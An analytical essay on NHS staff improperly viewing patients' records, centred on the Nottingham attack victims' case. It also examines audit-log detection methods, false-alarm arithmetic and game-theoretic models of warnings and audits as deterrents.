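Even highly publicised cases may not be audited promptly. On 13 June 2023 Valdo Calocane killed Barnaby Webber, Grace O'Malley-Kumar and Ian Coates in Nottingham and seriously injured three other people. All six came to the emergency department of the Queen's Medical Centre, part of Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust, which employs about 19,000 people. The attack was national news, but the trust took twenty months to realise that its staff had been reading the victims' records.

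The trust's medical director told the public inquiry into the attacks that access depended on a person's role, not on the patient (Shehmar, 2025, *First Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar*). The main administration system displayed two warnings at login but none when a user opened a record, and the other four core systems had no warnings of their own. There was no break-the-glass override. Receptionists at the hospital's main entrance had the same access as ward receptionists, so they could read clinical information that their job did not require. The trust has since restricted them to non-clinical details.

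The discovery began when the families' solicitor wrote to Nottinghamshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust to ask who had opened the records. Some of that trust's employees worked in the emergency department at the Queen's Medical Centre, so on 4 October 2024 it asked Nottingham University Hospitals, a separate trust, whether any of them had opened the records. The hospital trust ran an audit in November, reported that none had, and closed the case. The log also named dozens of the hospital trust's own employees, but the request had not covered them.

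In December, Nottinghamshire Healthcare realised that one doctor worked for both trusts. Two parallel enquiries about this doctor followed, and neither trust knew that they concerned the same matter. In February 2025 the log confirmed that the doctor had opened all three dead victims' records on 19 June 2023, during a night shift in acute medicine. The hospital trust's Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for patient confidentiality, only then checked everyone else who had opened the records. On 12 February he reported that 20 to 30 accesses were probably improper.

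That first screening took a day. For almost sixteen of the twenty months before it, nobody asked any questions, and the questions people asked in the other four were too narrow.

kmfm's *Eleven NHS staff sacked for accessing medical records of Nottingham attack victims* reports that Emma Webber, Barnaby's mother, told Sky News in May 2026 that the snooping surfaced because the families insisted, not through due diligence. The trust's chronology supports her account. The families also had reason to be suspicious. The Independent's *Claims hospital staff accessed medical records ‘sickening’* reports that eleven Nottinghamshire Police employees had viewed material about the case without a legitimate reason, and that a special constable lost his post in December 2023 over footage of the aftermath.

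The trust also did not think to check the survivors' records until solicitors for two of them asked in March 2025. It then found probable snooping on both, and checked the third survivor's record on its own initiative, with a similar result.

### Deciding who had a reason

An audit of who opened a record can include people who had a legitimate reason to open it. In Nottingham, the first audits identified 98 people who had opened the dead victims' records. Managers interviewed those whose reasons were unclear, and a panel compared their accounts with shift patterns and lists of staff involved in the care. Shehmar (2026) reports in *Second Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* that the trust cleared 50 people at this stage and sent the other 48 to an outside investigator. Nine of the 48 were then found to have no case to answer, so about 60% of the 98 were ruled out before any disciplinary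 hearing.

The long delay made this sorting harder. The log recorded when each access happened but not why, and managers were asking in 2025 about a few minutes' work in June 2023. Some staff had left and did not reply. O'Malley-Kumar's father, a doctor, raised the possibility that employees were inventing justifications after the fact. The panel could check a claim to have treated a patient against the clinical notes, but other claims, such as having screened patients for research, are harder to check. The trust had 589 research projects recruiting at the time of the attack, and researchers were screening patients for them that day.

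The first audits had also missed people. The trust ran 455 computer systems and had checked only the five that all specialities used. In 2025 an independent barrister concluded that the trust had identified every access to the records it had audited. The trust later checked those five systems more fully and added four others. *Third Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (2026) reports that this found another 50 people who had opened the dead victims' records. By May 2026 the trust had cleared eight of them and sent five for formal investigation. It also found 542 more people who had opened the survivors' records. Many of them probably had good reasons, because the survivors went on receiving treatment, but the trust had not yet investigated them.

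In May 2026 Nottingham University Hospitals announced the first outcomes of its investigations into inappropriate access to the dead victims' records. *Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations* lists 11 dismissals, 12 final written warnings and two first written warnings among doctors, nurses, other registered professionals and clerical staff.

Reports of a second announcement later in the year disagree on the total number of dismissals. LBC's *More NHS staff sacked over access to Nottingham attack victims' medical records* says the trust had dismissed "a further 15" people, which would bring the total to 26. The Guardian's account, reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *Fifteen NHS staff sacked after accessing medical records of Valdo Calocane victims*, gives a total of 15 "so far", along with 15 final warnings and two first warnings.

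The Guardian is almost certainly right to read the figures in the second announcement as running totals. The number of first warnings, two, is the same as in May. If every figure were new, the trust would have disciplined 57 people over these records, but by May it had formally investigated only 53. The 15 dismissals therefore include the 11 from May, and the trust had dismissed four more people and given three more final warnings since then.

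### Southport and Cambridge

Other English cases became public in 2026, including one in May at University Hospitals of Liverpool Group. Dozens of its employees had opened the records of victims of the Southport attack of July 2024, in which three girls died and ten other people were injured. The news came nearly two years after the attack, a gap similar to that in the Nottingham case. Formosa Deportiva mentions the Southport case in its report on NHS England's response, a new policy of suspending suspected snoopers immediately.

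Cambridge University Hospitals responded much more quickly. In June 2026 a three-year-old boy was hurt in a crocodile pit in Cambridgeshire, and about 40 hospital staff opened his record. Henrys wrote in July, in *NHS staff snooping on medical records is ‘disgraceful breach of patient trust’*, that the trust had already reported itself to the data protection regulator and was checking whether they all had a legitimate reason to open it. In a separate case, the trust had recently dismissed five employees for improper access to patient records.

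The Cambridge figure of 40 is the number of people the trust had to check, and the number of improper accesses among them could be large or small. Twelve people had opened the record of the patient in section one by midnight, after an ordinary admission through the emergency department. A badly injured child may need surgeons, anaesthetists, intensive care nurses, radiographers, pharmacists and a safeguarding team, on several shifts. In Nottingham, half of the first 98 people had a reason that satisfied the panel.

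### What the English counts measure

Sky News and the Health Service Journal asked NHS trusts in England how many staff they had punished for snooping. Eastern Eye reports that 140 of 205 trusts replied. Over five years, these trusts had dismissed 214 people, suspended three and given 540 final written warnings. Government figures show that health service bodies reported 1,445 cases of inappropriate access to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, between 2019 and 2025.

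These figures count what employers found and chose to punish or report. Suppose a hospital has N improper accesses in a year, examines a share a of them, and recognises a share r of those as improper. It will then count

N × a × r

cases. A hospital with 1,000 improper accesses that examines 1% of them and recognises half will count five. A second hospital with only 100 improper accesses, which examines half of them and recognises half of those, will count 25. The second hospital has a tenth of the snooping and appears five times worse.

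The trusts that replied each dismissed, on average, about one person every three years. At that rate, a trust would take about 45 years to dismiss 15 people, the number Nottingham has dismissed over the records of three patients. Nottingham is a large trust and the case aroused unusual curiosity, but the trust also investigated everyone it could find who had opened those records, which no trust can do for all its patients.

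The same ambiguity affects comparisons between trusts. Shehmar says early replies from other trusts suggest Nottingham has more data breaches than comparable trusts. That could mean its staff snoop more, or that it finds and records more of the snooping.

The counts also use different units. Nottingham first reported the snooping on its three dead patients to the ICO as one incident, but later investigated 48 people. The ICO replied that the matter was outside its remit because data protection law covers only living people. A total of 1,445 reports could therefore involve many more employees, and it may leave out cases involving dead patients.

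A better estimate would need a random sample of all accesses, each investigated as thoroughly as those at Nottingham. Extrapolating from the famous cases would give far too high a rate, because few patients attract that much curiosity.

The ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, said in June 2026 that inappropriate access "is rare" and does not represent the behaviour of the vast majority of health care staff. The second claim is plausible, since the 48 people whom Nottingham first investigated formally are about one in 400 of its workforce, even though much of the city must have been talking about the records involved. His claim that snooping is rare is harder to support, because no one has measured how often staff look up people they know. A small share of staff can also affect many patients. If one Nottingham employee in 200 opened one acquaintance's record a year, about 95 patients a year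 would lose their privacy, and most would never find out.

### Why people look

Many of the incidents that Nottingham's data protection officer reported to the trust's audit committee involved one employee and one record, such as a relative's. These incidents may be more typical of snooping than the celebrity cases.

Motives vary widely, but the permission check tests only whether a user's role allows the access. Van den Bosch noted that the Leuven system worked from registered data, not intentions, and this applies even more to a hospital that uses roles alone. A curious doctor at Nottingham passed the check because doctors may open patients' records. A system that checked for a treatment relationship would have stopped some of the curious staff, particularly those in departments the victims never visited. It would have been less effective against emergency department staff who were on duty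 that day but had no part in the victims' care.

Snooping is more dangerous for the patient when it involves family conflict. Eastern Eye reports that one NHS employee in the Sky News and Health Service Journal investigation had opened a spouse's record in what the employer called a "potential domestic violence situation". A record can reveal a new address, a pregnancy, or what the patient has told a doctor about the marriage. The system treats the spouse like any other patient, because an employee's role doesn't show who they are married to. Even a treatment-relationship check would fail if the spouse were on the employee's ward.

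People who snoop for money often have jobs that require them to open many records. Montefiore Medical Center in New York announced in 2020 that a former employee had stolen the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of about 4,000 patients over two and a half years. A clerk needs these details for registration and billing, so each theft can look like ordinary work. Selling a famous patient's secrets requires only one record, as the Fawcett case showed. In June 2026 the ICO cautioned a former health care worker for trying to obtain and sell the Princess of Wales's medical records, according to Henrys.

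Some employees open records because they are worried about someone. A clerk might check whether her father's scan has been booked, or a nurse who helped resuscitate a man might open his record a few days later to find out whether he lived. Nottingham tells new staff never to open their own records or those of family, friends or colleagues. However, its investigation checklist classes looking up a close relative's appointment as a minor breach, which calls for retraining and a written note on the employee's file.

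Clinicians also open records to learn from them. The barrister who reviewed Nottingham's cleared cases found one such access, which he considered in good faith and for very limited purposes. The trust accepted it as legitimate, but then told the team that clinicians who have not been involved in a patient's care should not open the record for education. In spring 2026, a trust working group was still discussing how to clarify this guidance.

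## Finding improper access in millions of log entries

The motives behind snooping leave no mark in the access log. A nurse who opens a record to give a medicine and a nurse who opens it because she knows the patient produce the same kind of entry. Rule, Chiang and Hribar, in *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity*, reviewed 85 studies based on such logs. They report that virtually all American record systems log at least the user, the record, the time and the action. Many systems add more, such as the computer, as in these lines from their sample log:

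| Time | User | Record | Action | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:04:52 | DOEJOHN | 105837489 | View problem list | MED1238 |
| 13:05:02 | DOEJOHN | 105837489 | View note | MED1238 |
| 13:05:32 | SMITHJANE | 107483726 | View patient summary | MED2938 |
| 13:13:32 | SMITHJANE | 107483726 | View patient summary | MED2938 |

Jane Smith opened the same patient's summary twice in eight minutes. The log has no column for the reason, so an auditor can't tell from it whether she was waiting for a result or taking a second look at her neighbour's file.

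American rules make the logs more reliable but do not fill that gap. The federal office that oversees the certification of health record software (ONC, 2020) requires certified systems to follow a published standard for what the log contains and to take the time from synchronised clocks. Accurate times matter because a reviewer often needs to know whether a referral came before or after someone opened the record. The software must also record any change to the log's status, so that switching it off leaves a trace.

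The action column also needs careful reading. Rule and colleagues found few studies that had checked logs against direct observation. In one, researchers had assigned 5.9% of logged actions to the wrong activity. Another overestimated the time clinicians spent in the record during a patient's visit by 43% (4.3 minutes instead of 3.0). A manager who relies on the log to accuse a nurse of improper access could therefore overstate how long the nurse read the file.

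### Complaints, spot checks and flags

The simplest search starts with a particular patient or employee. If a patient complains, a privacy officer lists everyone who opened that patient's record. If a manager has doubts about an employee, the officer lists every record that employee opened. NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals* (last edited on 8 July 2026) calls these searches patient-level and user-level monitoring. "IG" is information governance, the NHS term for managing data properly. Under the guidance, hospitals should check the logs whenever a patient or employee raises a concern, and should also review overrides of privacy controls.

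To find snooping that nobody has complained about, a hospital needs some way to choose entries. NHS England lists eleven flags. Some compare the employee with the patient, and mark an access when the two have the same name, work together, are related or live near each other. Others concern the patient, who may have died, be well known locally or nationally, or have a record that has been inactive for more than a year. The rest look for odd patterns:

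- an employee opens several records with the same surname;
- an employee opens far more records than usual;
- staff open one record far more often than usual;
- an employee with no child-specific role opens a child's record.

A hospital without automatic monitoring should check access reports by hand at regular intervals. NHS England acknowledges that the number of accesses makes this difficult, and advises concentrating on the riskier ones, for example by comparing a report of who used a system with a list of long-inactive records. It says that people who work closely with a team are often best placed to notice unusual activity, but doesn't discuss the fact that they are also the most likely to be friends with the employee in question.

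Some record systems can apply the flags and raise an alert as the access happens. This may require extra staff and links to other systems. The neighbour flag, for instance, needs employees' home addresses, which are normally kept in the personnel system. NHS England lets each hospital decide how often to audit and which alerts to use, based on its own judgment of risk.

Each flag also marks proper access. In a town where the hospital is the largest employer, many patients are colleagues or neighbours of staff. Staff have to open dead patients' records to complete death certificates, answer coroners and review what went wrong. A receptionist checking in a patient who returns after five healthy years has to open an inactive record. The flags also miss some improper access. If a staff member looks up a former partner who has a different surname and has moved across the city, no flag is raised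 unless the hospital knows about the relationship.

Extreme cases of improper access are easiest to detect by volume. In a case study by CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, someone using one emergency room employee's login viewed summary information on more than 763,000 patients between late 2009 and July 2011. Other employees in the same job normally opened 12,100. At an even pace, the login would have passed 12,100 in about ten days, so even a generous limit on patients viewed would have exposed it long before July 2011. Such a limit would not detect a nurse who improperly reads one file.

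### How often the flags are right

Hospitals adopted these rules because they seemed logical. A Vanderbilt University thesis, *Flagging and Ranking Suspicious Accesses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, states that rule-based auditing was prevalent but that nobody had evaluated it empirically. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) evaluated such rules on a week of real data containing eight million accesses. Five simple clinical reasons explained between 16% and 43% of the accesses that the rules flagged.

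That is a minimum for the false positives, because the remaining 57% to 84% of alerts had only failed five simple tests, and some of those employees may have had a legitimate reason that the tests didn't cover. To find the true hit rate, someone would have to fully investigate a sample of the remaining alerts.

The Nottingham investigation gives a rare indication of how often a flag on access to dead patients' records is right. About 60% of the first 98 people who had opened the victims' records had no case to answer, so a flag would have been right at most 40% of the time. Few dead patients attract that much curiosity, so the flag is probably right much less often on an ordinary day.

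### Explaining accesses from other hospital data

A hospital can also filter out every access that has an evident reason and review the rest. Fabbri and LeFevre developed this approach at the University of Michigan in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). They assume that the reason for most accesses is already somewhere in the hospital's database, in an appointment, a prescription or an X-ray request.

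They define an explanation template as a query that traces a path through the database. The path begins at the patient named in a log entry and must end at the user named in the same entry. The simplest one runs through the appointments table:

patient in the log → patient in an appointment → doctor in that appointment → user in the log

The query returns every log entry where the patient had an appointment with the person who opened the record, and a program can turn each result into a sentence with the names and date. An appointment with another doctor doesn't alone explain the access, because the path doesn't lead back to the person who opened the record. A longer template can link the appointment to its doctor, that doctor to a department, and the department to a second doctor who works there and opened the record.

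The hospital in Leuven checked similar links before granting access to a record. Missing data is less dangerous when the links are checked afterwards, because an unrecorded consultation then adds an entry to the review list instead of blocking the doctor until she uses the override.

Writing templates by hand is tedious, and no single administrator knows all the reasons people open records. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore wrote a program that mines them from the log:

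1. It starts with every permitted link that leads from the patient in the log to another table.
2. It extends each path by one link and counts how many log entries fit. This count is the path's support.
3. It drops any path whose support is below a threshold, which was 1% in the Michigan test. Adding links can only reduce the number of matching entries, so no extension of a dropped path could qualify.
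4. It saves each path that arrives back at the user, and continues until it reaches a maximum length.

The program produced 277 templates from six days of data, which Fabbri and LeFevre considered few enough for an administrator to check. An administrator needs to check them because a frequent path is not always a good reason for access. The threshold also excludes rare reasons. The program missed one template that Fabbri and LeFevre had written by hand, for a hospital visit with the doctor who opened the record, because it had too little support.

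### Inferring who works together

Appointments usually name the doctor but not the nurse who assists. Department codes don't reliably link the two, because a children's doctor and a children's nurse at Michigan had different codes. Fabbri and LeFevre instead inferred working groups from the log, assuming that people who work together open the same records.

They gave each pair of users u and v a weight

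W(u, v) = Σ 1/nᵢ²

where the sum covers every patient i whose record both users opened, and nᵢ is the number of users who opened that record. Suppose two users share one patient whose record only they opened, and another whose record three people opened. Their weight is 1/4 + 1/9, or about 0.36. Sharing a patient whose record a hundred people opened adds only 1/10,000. This is a useful property for catching snoopers, since a crowd of curious employees who all open a celebrity's record barely become linked by it.

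A clustering program then divided the users into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them, and kept subdividing those groups to a depth of eight levels. One of the 33 groups at the top level clearly belonged to the cancer centre. Another covered psychiatric care and included medical students, who were on a psychiatry rotation that week. Because students soon move to other rotations, a hospital has to recompute the groups regularly. The data were anonymous, so Fabbri and LeFevre could judge the groups only by department codes.

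### The Michigan test

Fabbri and LeFevre used a real log covering one week, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. A few templates written by hand explained 90% of the accesses. After using the first six days to identify groups of users who worked together, they could explain over 94% of accesses on the seventh.

Most of that success comes from one template, which treats an access as explained if the same user has opened the same record before. Repeat accesses make up most of the log, and people treating a patient often return to the record. But the template also treats a snooper's second access as explained because of the first. To detect misuse, an auditor therefore needs a reason for each user's first access to each patient's record.

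First accesses were much harder to explain. Appointments, visits and documents linking the patient directly to the user explained only 11% of them. The researchers noticed that many of the unexplained users worked in radiology, pathology and pharmacy, which serve the whole hospital and rarely have appointments, so they also obtained the tables of laboratory, medication and radiology orders. With these tables, the shortest templates explained 34% of first accesses on the seventh day, compared with 13% without them. Templates that also used the working groups explained 73%.

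With this added reach, the templates can also explain accesses that had no legitimate reason. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre generated a fake log of the same size by pairing users and patients at random, and counted how many fake accesses the templates explained. Precision, the share of explained accesses that were real, was about 93% with the top-level groups and only appointments, visits and documents. It fell to 66% when they added the order tables, so the templates explained about one fake access for every two real ones.

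Real snooping is also harder to detect than a random pairing of user and patient, because snoopers look up colleagues, relatives and patients on nearby wards, with whom they are more likely to have some link. No one at Michigan labelled any access as proper or improper, so the test did not measure how many snoopers would be missed because their access had an explanation.

### A link that excuses and a reason that leaves no trace

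Suppose a doctor has an appointment to treat a colleague's sore knee and then reads the colleague's psychiatric notes. The appointment template explains the access because the appointment connects the doctor with the patient, whichever part of the record the doctor opens. The template's simple form does not compare dates either, so someone who treated a patient once could keep a valid explanation for as long as the appointment stays in the data. Fabbri and LeFevre allow for extra conditions, such as requiring an access to follow an earlier event, but their mining program did not produce templates with them.

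Group templates count access by more people as explained. If a nurse's former husband has an appointment with the doctor she usually works with, the template counts her opening his record as explained, even if she was off duty that day.

The opposite error, treating proper access as suspect, affects people whose work leaves no record. At Michigan, the four departments with the most unexplained accesses were paging and information services, anaesthesia, health information management, and a team of nurses who help other wards with intravenous lines. Patients plainly needed these employees, but nothing in the data connected them with particular patients.

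A Finnish hospital district had the same difficulty with its own version of the check. Ristimäki, Pohjanvuori and Pätsi (2015), in *Preliminary validation of treatment relationship confirmed by event log applications*, used real logs from two days and looked for a treatment relationship in referrals, bookings, admissions and staff rotas. They could not confirm one for 1.6% to 3.2% of log entries in the four main care sectors, or for 7.2% in the radiology system. They then examined the non-surgical sector's viewing entries one by one. About a third of the unconfirmed entries came from medical support services, and about a quarter from missing or wrong data on working units. Another third fell under "all other reasons", which needed more analysis. They stress that they were reporting on data quality, not misuse.

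Better data therefore improves this method more than a more sophisticated program does. Fabbri and Lefevre (2013), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, added the patient's diagnosis, which can explain an access by a specialist who has no recorded appointment with the patient. However, it can also make snooping by any specialist in the relevant field appear legitimate.

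### Searching for unusual behaviour

Statistical methods measure how unusual an access or a user is, without relying on a stated reason for the access. Chen and Malin's community-based method, as described by Fabbri and LeFevre, compares each user with the people who open similar records and raises an alert when the user differs too much from them. The test used a real hospital's log with simulated offenders added to the real users, because the log had no labels showing who had snooped.

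This method is suited to detecting an employee whose overall pattern of access is unusual, such as a clerk who copies the details of thousands of patients. Fabbri and LeFevre object that it evaluates users rather than individual accesses, so it is poorly suited to detecting a generally well-behaved employee who looks up one celebrity. The result is also hard to discuss with the employee, who cannot answer an accusation based only on how much they differ from their colleagues.

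A supervised model learns from examples that people have already judged. Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access*, used two months of real logs and other hospital data to describe each access by 26 features likely to indicate snooping. Privacy officers labelled selected accesses as suspicious or appropriate, giving 1,291 examples. The researchers trained two standard models on them: logistic regression, which weighs the features to produce a probability, and a support vector machine, which looks for the widest boundary between the two classes. The models detected 76% and 79% of a separate set of 58 accesses already known to be inappropriate.

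This is some of the best evidence available, because both the accesses and the judgments were real. But a set that contains only improper accesses can show how many of them a model catches, not how many proper ones it would flag, and a hospital needs to know both. The 1,291 examples can't show the second figure either, because the researchers selected them rather than drawing them at random from the log.

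The labels depend on what privacy officers consider improper, which changes over time. Pye (2026), in *Doctors given new guidance on how to lawfully access health records*, reports that NHS England updated its July guidance for staff in August, with examples of lawful and unlawful access, after the British Medical Association asked for clarifications. A model trained on decisions made before such a change will keep applying the old standard.

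Collaborative filtering comes from software that recommends films based on what similar viewers liked. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) describes how Menon and colleagues used it in 2014 to compare users' actions with those of their peers. Their model learned from real accesses that experts had reviewed, and built a profile of each employee and each patient. It can therefore give extra weight to a patient whose record has attracted snoopers before, but it has little information about new employees or patients who have never visited the hospital.

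### Tests on invented logs

Hospitals seldom share access logs, so much of the newer research uses synthetic ones. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues, 2026) uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each access into a few numbers, with some randomness, and then tries to reconstruct the original. Once the network has learned to reconstruct ordinary accesses, it does badly on unusual ones, so a large reconstruction error raises an alert.

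Iqbal and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) with recall (the share of improper accesses caught). Their log was synthetic, with invented roles, departments, times and frequencies, so the score measures how well the network separates patterns that the simulation made different. They note that tests on real audit logs are rare.

Hoang simulated 500 sessions of record exchange among eight health care providers and made 99 of the sessions anomalous. Simple rules caught all 99 with a precision of about 0.85, using details such as the hour, the days since the patient's discharge, and whether the user's organisation matched the one that held the record. Isolation Forest, a method that splits the data at random and flags points that are quickly separated from the rest, produced fewer alerts but missed some of the anomalies. Hoang proposes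 starting with rules for coverage and using Isolation Forest to decide which alerts to read first.

The perfect recall is less impressive than it sounds, because the same researchers invented the anomalies and chose the details available to the rules. Results on invented data can also vary greatly with how researchers set up the task. In one set of tests on their own simulated hospital log, Yeng and colleagues obtained a best precision of 0.655. When they trained models to separate malicious from non-malicious practice, three reached 0.998.

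### A week's unexplained accesses

If 94% of the 4.5 million accesses in Michigan's one-week log have an explanation, 270,000 do not. Reviewing them at an assumed five minutes each would take 22,500 hours. The hospital system, which has 12,000 users, would need about 560 people working forty hours a week to keep up.

Grouping the 270,000 entries by user and patient doesn't help, because the repeat template already counts every later access by the same user to the same patient as explained. Each entry therefore involves a different pair of user and patient. The 270,000 is an upper estimate, since the method explained *over* 94%. The week contained about 500,000 such pairs. If the fuller set of templates explained 73% of first accesses all week, as it did on the seventh day, about 135,000 would remain unexplained and take 11,250 hours to review.

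Five minutes is also optimistic, because it gives a reviewer time to check the rota and the notes but not to telephone a ward, wait for an answer and interview an employee. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don't Access That Medical Record If You Don't Have To* (2018) reports that its privacy office, which used the monitoring software Protenus, received and investigated about 20 to 40 cases a month and had so far identified 237 violations. At 40 cases a month, that office would need more than 500 years to investigate 270,000.

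### Why most alerts are false

Reviewers could read fewer entries if a detector picked out the suspicious ones. How useful its alerts are depends on three numbers: the share of all accesses that are improper (b), the share of improper accesses that the detector catches (s), and the share of proper accesses that it flags by mistake (f). By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alert is right is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

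Suppose one access in 10,000 is improper. Nobody knows the real rate, but this would mean 450 improper accesses a week at Michigan's volume, so the assumed rate is not low. Suppose also that the detector catches 80% of them, about as many as the better of Boxwala and colleagues' models, and wrongly flags only 1% of proper accesses. In a million accesses, it would catch 80 of the 100 improper ones and flag 9,999 proper ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct.

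| Assumption | Alerts per million accesses | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10,079 | 0.8% |
| Detector catches every improper access | 10,099 | 1.0% |
| Snooping is ten times as common | 10,790 | 7.4% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1% of proper accesses | 1,080 | 7.4% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.01% of proper accesses | 180 | 44% |

Because proper accesses far outnumber improper ones, the result depends almost entirely on how rarely the detector wrongly flags honest staff, and catching more snoopers hardly changes it. The average user at Michigan produced about 375 log entries in the week, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would flag the average honest employee nearly four times a week.

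By the same arithmetic, the results on synthetic data are weaker than they look. About a fifth of Hoang's sessions (99 of 500) were anomalous. The rules caught all 99 with a precision of 0.85, which implies about 17 false positives among the 401 normal sessions, or roughly 4%. If the rules had the same detection and false positive rates on a log where one access in 10,000 was improper, only about one alert in 400 would be right.

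A hospital can reduce reviewers' workload by combining methods. If it applied the flags for colleagues, relatives and neighbours only to the 270,000 unexplained accesses, and the flags marked 1% of those, reviewers would have 2,700 alerts a week. At five minutes each, that is 225 hours, or work for about six people. The 1% is an assumption, which a hospital could check in an afternoon. The combination would miss a nurse who reads the notes of a colleague on her own ward, because the treatment data explain her access. It would also miss a clerk who looks up a stranger from the news, unless the hospital had flagged the patient as well known. Even six reviewers may be more than a hospital will pay for, and if it reads only some of the alerts, staff may learn which ones it ignores.

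A hospital could measure the share of improper accesses by reviewing a random sample. If reviewers examined 30,000 accesses and found none improper, the hospital could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 2,500 hours, somewhat more than a year's work for one person. The bound would hold only if the reviewers recognised improper accesses, which in Nottingham often required interviews.

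## Whether warnings, audits and punishment deter staff

A hospital that reviews only a small part of its access log can still prevent snooping if employees think the risk of being caught and punished outweighs what they would gain by looking. Their judgment depends on how likely they think an audit is and on what happens to people who fail one.

### The audit rate at which snooping stops paying

Suppose a nurse is tempted to open a neighbour's record. If nobody audits the access, she gains G, the value to her of satisfying her curiosity. If somebody does, she loses L, which could be an awkward interview or her job. With an audit probability of q, her average payoff is

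(1 − q)G − qL.

This reaches zero at q = G/(G + L), and above that threshold the expected loss from snooping exceeds the expected gain. With G = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

A privacy office would struggle to audit even 4.8% of accesses at random. For Michigan's 4.5 million weekly accesses, this would take about 450 full-time reviewers, at five minutes per access. Flags reduce the work, because only the probability of auditing improper accesses, q, matters for deterrence. But for snooping that raises no flag, q may be close to zero however many alerts the hospital reviews.

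Deterrence also depends on auditors judging accesses correctly. If they accept half of snoopers' excuses, the hospital has to audit about 9.5% of improper accesses to get the same effect.

Doubling the punishment, L, from 20 to 40 lowers the threshold to 2.4%. In theory, this works about as well as doubling the audits, and it costs the privacy office almost nothing. The calculation assumes that employees know both numbers and weigh them calmly. It also assumes that they have a job and a reputation to lose, which an AI agent may not have.

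### Warning only some users

A hospital can get more deterrence from the same number of audits by choosing whom to warn. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, worked this out as a "signaling audit game" between an auditor and an employee who may be a snooper. Alerts arrive one at a time, and each goes through the same steps:

1. A user asks for a record, and the request matches a flag, such as a shared surname.
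2. The system decides at once whether to show a warning, which might read "Your access may be investigated. Would you like to proceed?"
3. A warned user proceeds or quits. An unwarned user gets the record without any message.
4. At the end of the day, auditors examine some of the alerts. The chance of an audit depends on whether the user saw a warning.

The auditor first commits to a policy, and the snooper responds knowing what it is. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Police in Los Angeles used a related model to randomise checkpoints on the roads at the city's airport.

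Suppose a nurse gains G = 1 from opening a record if she isn't audited and loses L = 20 if she is. If the hospital can audit 2% of its alerts and spreads those audits evenly, her average payoff is 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58, so she opens the record. Warning everyone doesn't change her decision, because the risk of an audit is still 2%.

Suppose instead that the system warns 420 of the thousand users, chosen at random, and the auditors choose all 20 audits from this group. A warned user faces a 20/420, or 4.8%, risk of being audited, which is just enough to make a snooper quit. The other 580 users see no warning and face no audit. The hospital therefore prevents 42% of snooping attempts with the same 20 audits that previously prevented none.

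The nurse's average payoff is still 0.58, because she gets the record safely 58% of the time and nothing otherwise. Yan and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best policies with and without warnings always have the same overall audit probability and give the snooper the same expected payoff. The auditor never does worse with warnings and usually does better, because a snooper who quits does no harm, while one who takes the risk is usually not caught.

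If everyone behaves as the model assumes, the auditors never catch anybody. Snoopers who see a warning back out, and nobody audits those who don't see one, so all 20 audits are of honest users who saw the warning and carried on. A hospital that judged the programme by the number of offenders caught would conclude that it had failed.

### The test on Vanderbilt's log

Yan and colleagues tested the game on the access log of Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which already showed warnings for some records but had not optimised the warnings. The data covered 56 working days in 2017 and included about 10.75 million accesses and more than 26,000 alerts. For each of 15 test days, they used the previous 41 working days to predict how many alerts were still to come, so the auditor would not use the budget too early or too late.

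The researchers based the gains and losses on a domain expert's judgment. The last column below gives the threshold, G/(G + L), calculated from those values.

| What employee and patient share | Alerts a day | Snooper's gain | Snooper's loss if audited | Audit probability that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 197 | 400 | 2,000 | 16.7% |
| Department | 29 | 400 | 2,250 | 15.1% |
| Neighbourhood (within half a mile) | 140 | 450 | 2,500 | 15.3% |
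| Address | 11 | 600 | 2,500 | 19.4% |
| Surname and neighbourhood | 25 | 650 | 3,000 | 17.8% |
| Surname and address | 15 | 700 | 5,000 | 12.3% |
| Surname, address and neighbourhood | 43 | 800 | 6,000 | 11.8% |

The hospital averaged about 461 alerts a day. With 50 audits a day, it could examine about 11% of them. That is below every threshold in the table, so without warnings a rational snooper would go ahead.

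Compared with the best policy without warnings, the game reduced the auditor's expected loss by 16% with 30 audits a day, 47% with 50, and 77% with 70. The reduction rises steeply because, by the thresholds in the table, about 72 audits a day would deter every kind of flagged snooping without warnings. A hospital with 70 therefore needs warnings only to make up for a shortfall of about two audits a day.

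These percentages were calculated from the number and timing of alerts in the log and a model of a snooper's behaviour, so nobody was observed being tempted, warned or deterred. They also depend on the expert's estimates. If employees feared an audit half as much as the expert assumed, the hospital would need about 125 audits a day instead of 72.

### Proper users who turn back

Warnings can also deter staff who have a legitimate reason to open a record. In three months of Vanderbilt's alert logs, 18.6% of users who saw a warning did not go on to open the record. Yan and colleagues assume all of these users had a legitimate reason, because snooping is rare, and count each one as a loss to the auditor.

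Whether warnings are worth having depends on how many proper users they turn away. The model assumes at most one snooper a day, and the best policy warns only on the type of alert that the snooper would find most attractive. If that type is the shared surname, with 197 alerts a day, a hospital that does 50 audits a day could make its warnings credible on roughly 65% of those alerts. About 24 proper users a day would then turn back, and the hospital would have a 65% chance of stopping one snooper. That is about 37 abandoned proper requests for each improper one prevented.

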